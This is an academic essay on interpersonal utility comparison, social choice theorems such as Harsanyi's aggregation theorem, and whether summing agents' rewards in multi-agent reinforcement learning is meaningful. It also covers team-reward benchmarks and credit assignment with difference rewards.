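Even with comparable units, some statements about the total are not meaningful. Plan B's sum is 12.5% larger than plan A's in the first row and about 5.6% larger in the second, although only the second agent's zero has changed. Shilov and colleagues prove that the meaningful statements about such totals are those built from ratios of differences. A designer can therefore say that moving from today's routing to plan A helps twice as much as moving to plan B, but not that plan A is 10% better, because that percentage depends on where the agents'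 zeros lie. The price of anarchy changed for the same reason when the access road was included.

### Which welfare functions each level permits

We can now ask which welfare functions give the same ranking after every permitted change. The classical theorems cover welfare functions that work for any utilities the agents might have and that meet two conditions. Under the Pareto condition, if every agent gets more utility from $x$ than from $y$, the welfare function ranks $x$ higher. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on the utilities the agents get from those two outcomes. Many of the theorems add anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when agents swap utilities.

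Sen proved the result for cardinal utility without comparison in 1970, and d'Aspremont and Gevers proved the one for unit comparability. Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) surveys these results and his own for full comparability. Shilov and colleagues restate them for engineers who control shared systems such as power grids. Their version uses costs, so max-min becomes a rule for minimizing the largest cost, but the table below uses utilities.

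| Level | Permitted change | What remains under Pareto and independence |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal, no comparison | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | One agent's utility alone (dictatorship) |
| Ordinal level | $\phi(u_i)$ | The utility of one agent, picked by name or by rank; with anonymity and a minimal equity condition, the worst-off agent's |
| Unit | $a u_i + b_i$ | A weighted sum; with anonymity, the plain sum |
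| Full | $a u_i + b$ | The mean plus a term for how unequal the utilities are; this includes the sum, max-min and mixtures of the two |

The proof for the plain sum can be illustrated with two agents. Take two outcomes with utilities (1, 7) and (5, 3), which both add up to 8. By anonymity, (5, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 5), so we can compare (1, 7) with (3, 5) instead. Each agent's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 1 from the first agent's utility and 5 from the second's in both outcomes, which leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). These differ only by a swap, so anonymity makes them equally good, and the original outcomes must be equally good too. The same procedure works for any two lists with equal sums. If one sum is larger, a strict form of the Pareto condition makes that outcome better. For example, (5, 4) is better than (5, 3), which is as good as (1, 7). The swap already assumes comparable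 units, since it treats a 3 for one agent as interchangeable with a 3 for the other.

A designer who maximises the sum of utilities gives no weight to who is badly off. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, describes someone who gets less utility from any given income because of a disability. Maximising the sum would give that person a smaller share of the income.

Level comparability leads to the opposite extreme. Suppose a change raises a worse-off agent from 1 to 2 and lowers a better-off agent from 100 to 3. In a second case, the worse-off agent also rises from 1 to 2, but the better-off agent falls only from 4 to 3. The four numbers are in the same order in both cases, so an increasing function can turn one case into the other, and the rule must decide both the same way. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider conflicts between two agents where one is worse off than the other under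 both outcomes and nobody else is affected. They show that if agents who are indifferent between all outcomes must have no influence, the rule favours either the worse-off agent in every such conflict or the better-off agent in every such conflict. Excluding the rule that always favours the better-off leaves leximin, a version of max-min that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off agent, then the third, and so on.

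Full comparability permits compromises between the sum and max-min, but Roberts points out that it has limits. Suppose a designer finds utilities of (10, 10) exactly as good as (8, 14). Halving or doubling every utility's distance from 10 must leave the ranking unchanged, so (10, 10) must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). One rule consistent with this is two thirds of the mean plus one third of the minimum, which equals 10 in all four cases. But no permissible rule suits a designer who accepts (8, 14) as equal to (10, 10) but finds the gap in (6, 18) too wide. The rule also cannot be stricter about inequality when everyone is poor, because adding the same constant to every utility must preserve the ranking too, and this could turn a poor group into a rich one.

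### Without comparisons, one agent decides

vNM utilities contain more than an order, so one might expect them to permit more than voting does. Independence cancels the advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the column agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5 from exploiting the row agent. Multiplying by 500 and subtracting 1,500 turns these into 0 and 1,000. With only two outcomes in view, the size of the gap says nothing, since a suitable scale can give it any size. It takes a third outcome to show that one gap is twice another, and independence forbids using a third outcome.

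For each pair, only the agents' orders of preference remain, which is the situation Kenneth Arrow studied in 1951. A majority vote over such orders may give no ranking. If one agent ranks $x$ over $y$ over $z$, another $y$ over $z$ over $x$, and another $z$ over $x$ over $y$, then majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Arrow proved that every rule based on orders alone fails in some way unless it always follows the same agent. Sen extended this result in 1970 to cardinal utilities that can't be compared between agents, and *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) restates his theorem.

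Shilov and colleagues instead write that no rule at this level satisfies the axioms they list, which are Pareto and independence. Taken literally, that is wrong, because ranking outcomes by agent 1's utility satisfies both, and no change of scale affects the ranking. In a Markov game, this rule would mean training all the agents on agent 1's reward. Sen's version also requires that there be no dictator, and d'Aspremont and Gevers likewise say that only dictatorial rules survive. Adding a no-dictator condition, or anonymity, would make the statement by Shilov and colleagues correct.

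The previous section's rescalings also lead us to expect dictatorship, which is a weighted sum with all the weight on one agent. When two agents have positive weight, they disagree on some outcomes, and rescaling one agent's utility can reverse the ranking of those outcomes.

The usual solution is to relax independence. If the rule may refer to one fixed baseline outcome, it can use the Nash product, and if it may refer to each agent's best and worst outcomes, it can normalise every agent's utility to run from 0 to 1. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, gives an outcome one point for each outcome that an agent ranks below it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gives 3 points to exploiting the other, 2 to mutual cooperation, 1 to mutual defection and 0 to being exploited. Whatever units the agents use, mutual cooperation wins with 4 points, against 3 for either exploitation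 outcome and 2 for mutual defection. But if we remove mutual defection, which nobody would have picked, the remaining three outcomes tie at 2 points each, so mutual cooperation beat exploitation only because mutual defection was on the list.

Social choice theorists have concluded from such rules that interpersonal comparisons are sufficient but not necessary. Baccelli disputes this. In the holiday example, Bangkok lay three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every permitted scale. That fraction is therefore comparable between people even if their utilities are not, and a 0-to-1 normalisation compares such fractions. The Borda count compares numbers of outcomes. On his account, relaxing independence allows another kind of interpersonal comparison. This seems right, so a designer who adopts one of these rules still has to defend treating equal fractions, or equal numbers of outcomes,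 as equally important.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding up agents' utilities. It seems at first to derive the sum from three premises without comparing utilities between agents.

1. Each agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, so a utility $u_i$ represents them.
2. The designer's own ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies the vNM axioms, so a utility $W$ represents it.
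3. The designer respects unanimity. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the designer. If at least one agent prefers the first lottery and none prefers the second, the designer prefers the first.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. It follows that there are positive weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i + c.$$

The proof starts from the indifference part of the third premise. If two lotteries give every agent the same expected utility, every agent is indifferent between them, so the designer is too. The designer's expected utility therefore depends only on the agents' expected utilities, and we can write $W = F(u_1, \dots, u_n)$ for some function $F$.

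Now toss a biased coin that gives lottery $p$ with probability $\lambda$ and lottery $q$ otherwise. Each agent's expected utility is $\lambda$ times its value at $p$ plus $1 - \lambda$ times its value at $q$. By the second premise, the same is true of the designer's. So for any two attainable lists of utilities $v$ and $v'$,

$$F\bigl(\lambda v + (1-\lambda) v'\bigr) = \lambda F(v) + (1-\lambda) F(v').$$

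Because $F$ respects averages in this way, one more unit for agent $i$ adds the same amount, $w_i$, to $F$ wherever we start. If some pair of lotteries differs only for agent $i$, the preference part of the third premise makes $w_i$ positive. No such pair exists when, for example, two agents always receive the same team reward. In that case only the sum of their weights is determined, and we can divide it between them as we like.

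Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict the result about dictators. Sen and Arrow require a single rule that handles all possible utilities. Harsanyi starts with a fixed set of agents, their fixed preferences, and a designer who already has a ranking, and proves that the ranking must have a certain form.

The weights come from that ranking. Suppose a designer is indifferent between mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the outcome in which the column agent exploits the row agent. Then $3w_1 + 3w_2 = 5w_2$, so the column agent's weight is 1.5 times the row agent's. A designer who favored the agents differently would have different weights, and both designers would satisfy all three premises.

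The weights also depend on the units of utility. If we replace $u_i$ with $a u_i$, we must replace $w_i$ with $w_i / a$ to keep the product $w_i u_i$ the same. Doubling the column agent's utilities therefore changes the weights from 1 and 1.5 to 1 and 0.75. The designer's ranking stays the same, but the column agent now has the smaller weight instead of the larger one. So we can say that a ranking gives every agent equal weight only after we fix the units. Adding returns with equal weights is one of infinitely many permissible choices.

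Blackorby and colleagues present a version that does give every agent equal weight. They look for a rule that covers every possible list of utility functions, and they add anonymity, which requires that swapping two agents' utility functions not change the ranking. That swap tests impartiality only if the same number means the same thing for both agents, so anonymity already assumes a common unit. Blackorby and colleagues say that all the principles they discuss need some interpersonal comparability.

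The second premise has drawn the most criticism. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond imagined a designer who is indifferent between two outcomes that favour different people, such as the two kinds of exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The designer must then also be indifferent between either outcome for certain and a coin toss between them, by the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives each agent a chance of being favoured. Harsanyi held that someone who decides for others has at least as much reason to be consistent about risk as someone who decides only for himself. Another response is to include the value of a fair chance in the agents' utilities. An outcome must then include how it came about, and a reward that depends only on the current state and actions could not express that history.

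### Whether the weighted sum adds up welfare

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed the objection in a 1991 essay. Both accept the mathematics, but they argue that the theorem describes the form of a ranking and does not show that the $u_i$ measure how well off anyone is.

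Suppose the first row of the table of plans gives the agents' true well-being. Plan B then has more total well-being, 9 to 8. Suppose also that both agents dislike risk to their well-being, with the square root of well-being as their vNM utility. The last row then gives their vNM utilities, and their equally weighted sum is higher for plan A. A designer who ranks plans by that sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but rejects the plan with more total well-being. In Blackorby and colleagues' terms, this designer follows a generalised form of utilitarianism, which adds up transformed utilities and can be averse to inequality.

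Even the use of addition is partly a matter of presentation. If $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected utility, then $e^{U_i}$ orders lotteries the same way, so it represents the same preferences. Ranking lotteries by the sum of the $U_i$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the $e^{U_i}$. We write a sum because the vNM theorem gives the scale on which agents maximise an average, which is convenient for calculation.

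Harsanyi replied that the vNM scale is more than a convenience, because what people will risk for an outcome shows how much it matters to them. On this view, someone who chooses Bangkok over a 70% chance of Cardiff shows something about how good Bangkok is for them. "Bernoulli's hypothesis" is the philosopher John Broome's name for the assumption that a prospect is as good for a person as its expected vNM utility. If the hypothesis is true, the objection fails. But it is a claim about what well-being is, and none of the three premises implies it. A person might, for example, turn down a gamble because they dislike gambling rather than because of how good the outcomes are.

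A more modest reply is to drop the claim about well-being. A designer may want only to respect the agents' preferences, and then it is enough that any ranking consistent with the three premises has the form of a weighted sum. This is probably the best reading for multi-agent learning, where a return that represents preferences is already a vNM utility and nobody has measured anything further, but it does not determine the weights.

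Harsanyi had another argument, published in 1953, that was meant to supply them. Imagine an observer who must rank outcomes without knowing which of the $n$ agents he will turn out to be. He has an equal chance of being each one, and he would have that agent's tastes as well as its circumstances. Let $V(x, i)$ be his utility for living through outcome $x$ as agent $i$. If he satisfies the vNM axioms, he ranks outcomes by

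$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(x, i).$$

When the observer imagines being agent $i$, he must adopt $i$'s preferences, so $V(x, i)$ can differ from $u_i(x)$ only by a positive affine transformation, $a_i u_i(x) + b_i$. The observer has the same probability, $1/n$, of being each agent, but each $u_i$ is still multiplied by a factor $a_i$, and the observer's own preferences determine these factors.

Suppose both agents gain from some change. The observer can express a judgment about whose gain is larger as a choice between two coin tosses. One would make him either the row agent after its gain or the column agent before its gain. The other would make him either the row agent before its gain or the column agent after its gain. If he prefers the first toss, he regards the row agent's gain as larger. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, offers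 this as one way to understand comparisons of gains. It doesn't show how the observer should choose, and two equally impartial observers might choose differently. Weymark's essay also applies the objection about well-being to this argument, since the $V(x, i)$ are vNM utilities.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison

The sceptical position is older than the theorems. In 1938, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of different people's satisfactions have no scientific basis because, in words that Sen quotes, "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". William Stanley Jevons had written almost the same sentence in 1871. He added that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, which corresponds to the factor $a_i$, and that we could never discover this difference if it applied in the same proportion to everything.

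Robbins acknowledged that people make such comparisons every day. He recalled a story about a high-caste Brahmin in India who, after hearing utilitarianism explained, said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins found the claim repugnant but could think of no observation that would refute it. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, and that economists who make it should say so.

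Sen describes how economists then tried to do without comparisons and for a time relied almost entirely on the Pareto condition, which cannot rank outcomes when one person gains and another loses. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks this did the subject great harm. He blames logical positivism, the philosophy that accepts only statements that can be checked by observation or proved by logic. He thinks it led Arrow to require any ethical method of combining preferences to satisfy independence, and led most economists to read Arrow's theorem as a paradox rather than as a sign that the method needed more information.

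*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with a passage in which Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, likens adding different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Bentham decided to add them anyway because he thought political reasoning would otherwise come to a stop. Binmore writes that rational ethics would have little or no content if comparisons were impossible. Harsanyi and the economist Peter Hammond share this view, but the three justify the comparisons differently.

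Harsanyi based comparisons of utility on what people have in common. Differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and an observer who knew those causes well enough could work out how he would feel in another person's place with that person's history. His judgements would then be predictions, and well-informed observers would tend to agree. This is plausible for two people choosing between a taxi and a train. A designer has much less basis for such comparisons if the agents are programs that have unrelated reward functions and don't act on anyone's behalf.

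Hammond treats individual welfare as a purely ethical concept. On this view, saying that one person's gain is larger than another's means that it should count for more in a decision. This avoids Robbins's objection, because nobody needs to look into anyone else's mind. But the comparison then can't justify the decision, because it only restates part of it. A designer who sets two agents' weights this way should defend them as a policy.

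Binmore uses evolution and custom to explain how people compare utilities. In his books on the social contract, people have preferences about being in someone else's position, much like those of Harsanyi's observer, because groups need a way to agree quickly on how to share things. Cultural evolution gradually aligns these preferences, so members of a society come to use a common rate of exchange between one person's units of utility and another's. This rate is real in the way a price is, and another society may have a different one, so Binmore's explanation doesn't require a true rate to discover.

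Each of these proposals adds psychology, an ethical judgement or a convention to the agents' own preferences. Robbins and Jevons were therefore right on the narrow point that matters for adding rewards, which is that a person's choices for himself do not determine the unit of his utility. It doesn't follow that comparisons are arbitrary. Pivato observes that some must be possible, since otherwise nobody could weigh his interests today against those of the person he will be in thirty years, who may have quite different tastes.

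Pivato also thinks that much of the trouble comes from demanding precise comparisons. In his model, a planner can judge which of two changes is the larger gain for some pairs, but not for others. Many utility functions fit these incomplete judgements, and the planner ranks one social change above another only if its total gain is larger under every one of them. Pivato proves that, under certain conditions, this is the least complete ranking available, in the sense that every ranking with a few basic properties, including forms of Pareto and anonymity, must agree with it wherever it ranks two changes.

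The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how precisely a designer must compare the agents' utilities. Mutual cooperation has the largest sum whenever the factor $k$ on the column agent's payoffs is between 2/3 and 1.5. A designer who is confident only that one unit of the column agent's utility is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 units of the row agent's can therefore choose mutual cooperation without fixing an exact value for $k$. If the range is 0.5 to 2, the designer can still rule out mutual defection, which has the smallest sum throughout that range, but cannot rank the other three outcomes.

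## Team rewards: one designer's goal or a sum of separate interests

Papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning often add the agents' rewards without giving any such range for $k$. Some don't need one, because only one person's goal is at stake. Others add up the interests of people who may disagree. Both cases can produce the same formula, but we can tell them apart by writing out the argument against summing and checking its premises.

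### The argument against summing

1. Each agent's reward expresses its own preferences, so its return is a vNM utility.
2. Those preferences fix the return only up to a positive affine transformation, which can differ between agents.
3. The joint policy (a policy for every agent) with the largest sum of returns depends on which transformations we choose.
4. So the agents' preferences alone do not determine which joint policy the sum favours.

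The conclusion is only that the sum does not follow from the agents' preferences. Something else, such as a price or an ethical judgement, could still set the units.

The third premise holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma but fails in some games. Multiplying any one agent's rewards by a large enough factor gives the highest sum to whatever joint policy is best for that agent. The joint policy with the highest sum is therefore independent of the units only if it is best for every agent, in which case the agents don't disagree about which policy is best.

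### One designer with many agents

The first premise is false when the agents have no preferences of their own. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe a designer who starts with a "world utility", a function that rates whole histories of a system, and then gives each agent a reward that should lead it to raise the world utility. For a group of planetary exploration vehicles, the world utility might be the quality of the scientific data they collect. Wolpert and Tumer contrast this with antitrust law, where legislators must work around goals that people already have. The designer can choose the vehicles' goals freely, and so doesn't need auctions or other ways to get agents to report their preferences honestly.

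When all agents receive the same team reward, only the designer's preferences matter, so there is one utility function however many agents there are. If each agent's copy of the return $G$ is multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, the copies still add up to a positive multiple of $G$ plus a constant, which ranks joint policies exactly as $G$ does. This is why Garrido-Merchán writes that cooperative multi-agent learning "can state an unambiguous objective". The remaining difficulty is getting agents that act separately to choose the same optimum. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

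An unambiguous objective may still be a bad one, so the designer has to think about what the team reward should encourage. *s$^3$* (2026) trains teams of language models with the reward

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1, \frac{\text{tokens generated by all agents}}{NL}\right)\right).$$

Here $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of agents, and $L$ is each agent's allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875, and a team that fails gets 0. The paper rejects a sum of individual scores because a larger team would get a higher reward just for its size. It rejects an average because each agent would get credit for being right itself, which encourages the agents to work separately and then argue toward a consensus. Both objections concern what the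 designer wants from the team, so neither requires comparing how much a correct answer means to different agents.

A sum of different rewards can also express one designer's goal. *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes robots that work in separate regions, each receiving the reward for its own region, and together maximise the average. The paper adds that a designer who wants to keep the full objective private could give each agent only part of it. In both cases, the designer's goal determines how the agents' rewards compare. If one robot reported its reward in the wrong units, the average would be wrong, and the designer could work out the correction factor.

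### Money and other shared units

The number of coins an agent has need not be its vNM utility, so the fact that agents' rewards already come in a common unit, such as coins or kilowatt-hours, is not by itself an objection to the second premise. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its coins, and it can either have 4 coins for certain or toss a fair coin for 9 or nothing. The toss pays more on average (4.5 coins), but the agent prefers the sure payment, which has a utility of 2, to the toss, which has an expected utility of 1.5. A total of coins therefore does not express the agent's preferences, and this is another case where the first premise fails.

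Economists say that utility is transferable if one agent can give up some utility and another can gain exactly that amount. Money makes this possible when each agent's utility has the form

$$u_i = v_i(x) + m_i,$$

where $x$ is the outcome, $m_i$ is the money that agent $i$ receives, and $v_i(x)$ is what the outcome is worth to it in money. An extra coin then always adds 1 to an agent's utility, however many coins it already has.

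Suppose two firms share a delivery robot. Plan A is worth 10 coins to the first firm and 4 to the second, while plan B is worth 7 and 9. Plan B has the larger sum, 16 to 14. If the firms choose plan B and the second pays the first 4 coins, they end up with 11 and 5, so both do better than under plan A. When utility is transferable, some set of payments can always make the plan with the larger sum better for every agent. If the second firm pays nothing, the first firm is 3 coins worse off under plan B, and the sum does not show whether the second firm's gain justifies that loss.

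We could double the second firm's utility without changing its preferences, and each coin would then add 2. Setting the value of a coin to 1 for everyone is a convention, and the possibility of payments is a good reason to adopt it. But the convention does not imply that a coin matters equally to everyone. Suppose each person's well-being equals the natural logarithm of their wealth, an assumption that itself makes an interpersonal comparison. Another 100 coins then add about 0.69 to the well-being of someone who has 100 coins and about 0.01 for someone who has 10,000.

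Physical units raise the same difficulty. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers households that export electricity to the grid and may have to limit how much they generate. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in every house, but the paper argues that treating a unit of utility as equally significant for every household is hard to justify without calibrating in detail what energy is worth to each customer. For a designer who wants to serve the households' preferences, the second premise is still true, and kilowatt-hours are only a convenient choice of units.

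### Agents that act for different people

Agents that receive the same reward may still serve different goals. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a group of friends who each send an agent to help choose a holiday. The reward is a list of quantities, including cost, hours of sun and number of museums nearby. All the friends get the same holiday, so they get the same list, but one may care mostly about sun and another about museums. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore classify problems by whose utility counts as well as by who receives which reward. The table below gives an example of each kind.

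| | One shared utility | A separate utility for each user | A welfare function over the users' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same reward for all** | Agents working for one company | Friends choosing a holiday | An observer who wants the holiday choice to be fair |
| **Different rewards** | Excluded as unrealistic | Commuters choosing a taxi or a train | An auction designed to serve all the bidders |

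They exclude the lower left case because even users with identical utility functions get different utilities from different returns. In the upper left case, a single agent that controls every action could replace all the agents, although it would have far more combinations of actions to consider. This suggests testing a team reward by asking whether a single controller would need to know how to balance several users' interests. If it would, designing the reward also requires comparing those interests.

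The argument against summing applies most clearly to research on networked agents, which learn by exchanging information with their neighbours. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), each agent has its own reward function, and the agents jointly maximise the average. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, says that agents in this setting "may have different preferences, i.e., reward functions", and may keep them private. If we take that description literally, the first two premises hold, and so does the third unless one joint policy is best for every agent. Averaging rewards instead of summing them makes no difference, because it scales every reward by the same factor. Privacy makes the problem worse, because agents that cannot see each other's reward functions cannot check whether the scales match.

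The formula is the same as the one for robots in separate regions. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) likewise defines the global reward as the sum of local rewards. That definition alone does not show whether the local rewards are parts of one goal, and neither does the usual terminology. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) notes that researchers commonly call the setting "fully cooperative" once they have aggregated all the agents' reward signals. The name fits the training objective, but the agents' owners may still disagree about what the agents should do.

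A learning algorithm cannot detect a mismatch in scale. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), agents estimate the average reward of a whole population by broadcasting their own rewards and passing on the ones they receive. Each reward carries a unique ID so no agent counts it twice. This gives every agent one entry in the average, but an agent whose rewards are ten times larger still has ten times the influence on it.

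An AI agent that works for several people needs a way to weigh their interests. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) adds up the expected returns of the people the agent acts for, called its principals, and lets each have a different discount factor. The paper presents the sum as flexible because multiplying a principal's rewards by a constant can give that principal any weight. But this also means that whoever sets the scale of the rewards chooses the weights.

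Different discount factors can affect the weights even when the rewards are in the same unit. Suppose the AI agent can get either 1 coin per step forever for the first principal, whose discount factor is 0.99, or 5 coins per step forever for the second, whose discount factor is 0.9. The returns are $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and $5/(1-0.9) = 50$, so the sum favours the first principal. If we instead multiply each principal's return by one minus their discount factor, it becomes a weighted average of coins per step. The values are then 1 and 5, so the sum favours the second principal, even though neither principal's preferences have changed.

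If principals supply their own reward functions, they have a reason to exaggerate, because a firm that multiplies its reported rewards by ten gets ten times the weight in the sum. Rădulescu and colleagues discuss mechanism design, which uses payments to remove the incentive to lie but requires agents to state their preferences exactly. Shilov and colleagues accept that an engineer's decision about how far to compare the agents' costs may rest on politics, social agreements or public sentiment.

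### What a collective return measures

Researchers also add up agents' returns to compare training methods, whether or not they trained the agents on the total. In two common test games, Clean Up and Harvest, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and agents get no reward for cleaning it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used versions where an agent can also punish another, which takes 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the punisher's.

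The collective return treats the agents' units as equal because every apple counts as 1, whoever picks it. It measures production alone unless agents punish each other, in which case it also includes a penalty of 51 per hit, an amount the game's designer chose. A group that picks 200 apples and lands two hits scores 98, less than a group that picks 100 apples and lands none. Wei and colleagues saw negative returns early in training, when untrained agents often punished each other.

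Wolpert and Tumer observe that a capitalist economy has no built-in world utility, although an economist can declare one from outside, such as average gross domestic product. Gross domestic product adds up goods at market prices. Similarly, the collective return in Harvest adds up apples, each of which the designer values at 1 for every agent. Neither total measures how much the goods matter to the people who get them. If the agents stood for two villages and one were starving, 100 apples would add the same amount to the score whichever village got them. If the agents don't stand for anyone, there is no welfare to measure, and the number of apples is a sensible test of whether an algorithm can sustain a shared resource.

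Recent benchmark suites report more than the total. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide nine environments, including Clean Up and three kinds of Harvest. They compare agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on a common reward, which they describe as typically the total payoff of all agents. In the open version of Harvest, the mean return was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the common reward. This is a large gain in production, but it isn't independent evidence that the total is the right goal, since the second group was trained on the total.

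Guo and colleagues also count cooperative behaviour directly, because they think returns alone cannot fully capture it. They count the river tiles that agents clean in Clean Up and the apples left on the map in Harvest. These counts don't require comparing the agents' rewards, but they can still mislead. Some agents trained to favour others left apples unpicked for them, which raised the number of apples on the map but reduced the harvest.

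The researchers also average across agents when they check whether a game is a social dilemma. One condition is that the average return is higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. Suppose two agents get 5 and 1 from mutual cooperation, and 1 and 2 from mutual defection. The averages are 3 and 1.5, so the condition holds, although the second agent prefers mutual defection. If we multiply the second agent's returns by 10, the averages become 7.5 and 10.5, and the condition fails. These problems cannot arise when all agents have the same role and rewards, but designers of a benchmark with unequal roles should check the condition for each agent separately.

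In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) extended Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules and tested eight language models in teams of five. They report the mean return per agent, which ranks teams of equal size in the same order as the total. For their version of Clean Up, they also calculate an effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. This is 5 if all five agents clean equally, 1 if one agent does everything, and about 1.9 if two agents split the work 60 to 40. For Harvest, they record how long the orchard lasts. No team kept it alive for a full 400-step trial, even though every model had a higher return than a simple program that ate apples as fast as possible.

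Wei and colleagues and the OpenSocialJax researchers report how evenly the agents share the returns, since a group's total can rise while one of its members loses. Their measures are based on the Gini coefficient, which divides the differences between agents' returns by the total, so they require more comparability than the sum does. For two agents with returns of 10 and 30, Wei and colleagues' equality score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5. Adding 10 to both returns raises it to about 0.67, even though the gap between the agents and the ranking of outcomes by their sum stay the same. The score is meaningful when returns count apples, because zero then means no apples, but it is arbitrary when returns are vNM utilities, because their zero point is arbitrary.

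## Credit assignment: dividing a shared reward among agents

A team reward gives every agent the same number, whatever each of them did. An agent that learns by trial and error needs information about how much its own actions changed that number. Researchers call the problem of working this out credit assignment. It is separate from the question of whose goal the team reward expresses, and until the end of this section we assume the goal is a single designer's.

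Suppose two robots, agents 1 and 2, pack crates, and the team reward is the number of crates packed. Agent 1 alone packs 10, agent 2 alone packs 4, and together they pack 20 because each can hold things steady for the other. If both rest, they pack none.

### Why agents learn slowly from a shared reward

In 1999, Wolpert and Tumer described the difficulty as one of signal and noise. Suppose 100 agents each choose at random between an action that adds 1 to the team reward and an action that subtracts 1. Switching from the worse action to the better one raises the team reward by 2, but the choices of the other 99 agents make it vary with a standard deviation of about 10. An agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the gap between the two average rewards was twice its standard error. If the agent saw only its own contribution, trying each action once would be enough.

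Wolpert and Tumer measure this with a ratio they call learnability. It is how much an agent's reward changes when that agent acts differently, divided by how much it changes when the other agents do. The ratio is low for a team reward in a large group and infinite for a reward that depends only on the agent's own actions.

The noise is worse during training because the other agents are still experimenting. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out that this experimenting makes each agent's corrections very noisy when there are many agents. Agents also see only part of their surroundings. A robot that happens to turn left just as an unseen teammate delivers a crate gets a reward for turning left. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such rewards spurious.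 They cite Claus and Boutilier (1998), who found that independent learners failed even in a game with two agents, three actions each and no changing state, because the learners could not tell a teammate's experiments from chance in the environment.

One could instead train a single controller that chooses every agent's actions. Sunehag and colleagues tried this on fairly simple two-agent tasks and found that it often produced one active agent and one "lazy" agent. Once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes with the first and lowers the team reward, so the controller learns to keep the second agent idle. They give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player has become the better scorer, shots by the other lead to fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and gets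 no practice.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to reward each agent for the difference it makes. If $r(s, a)$ is the team reward for the joint action $a$ in state $s$, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i = r(s, a) - r\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)\bigr),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as resting. The two robots pack 20 crates together. Without agent 1 there would be 4, so agent 1's difference reward is 16. Without agent 2 there would be 10, so agent 2's is 10. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

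Agent $i$ cannot affect the second term, because that term replaces its action with the default. Any change of action that raises $D_i$ by some amount therefore raises the team reward by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a set of rewards "factored" if an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that rewards stay factored if we subtract any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own move.

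The subtraction also removes noise. If the default action contributes nothing, each of the 100 agents has a difference reward of 1 or −1, whatever the others do. But a reward cannot always have both perfect alignment and perfect learnability. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer, two agents each pick a number, and the team reward is the product. Raising one number increases the product if the other is positive and decreases it if the other is negative, so a reward that depended only on an agent's own number would sometimes lead the agent to lower the team reward. With a default of 0, the difference reward is the whole product, so the subtraction removes no noise.

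The size of the credit depends on the default action. Suppose agent 1's default is to work at half speed, in which case the team would pack 15 crates. Agent 1's credit falls from 16 to 5, but its best action stays the same. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that alignment holds for every choice of default. This is reassuring for training, but it also means that 16 is not the only valid measure of agent 1's contribution.

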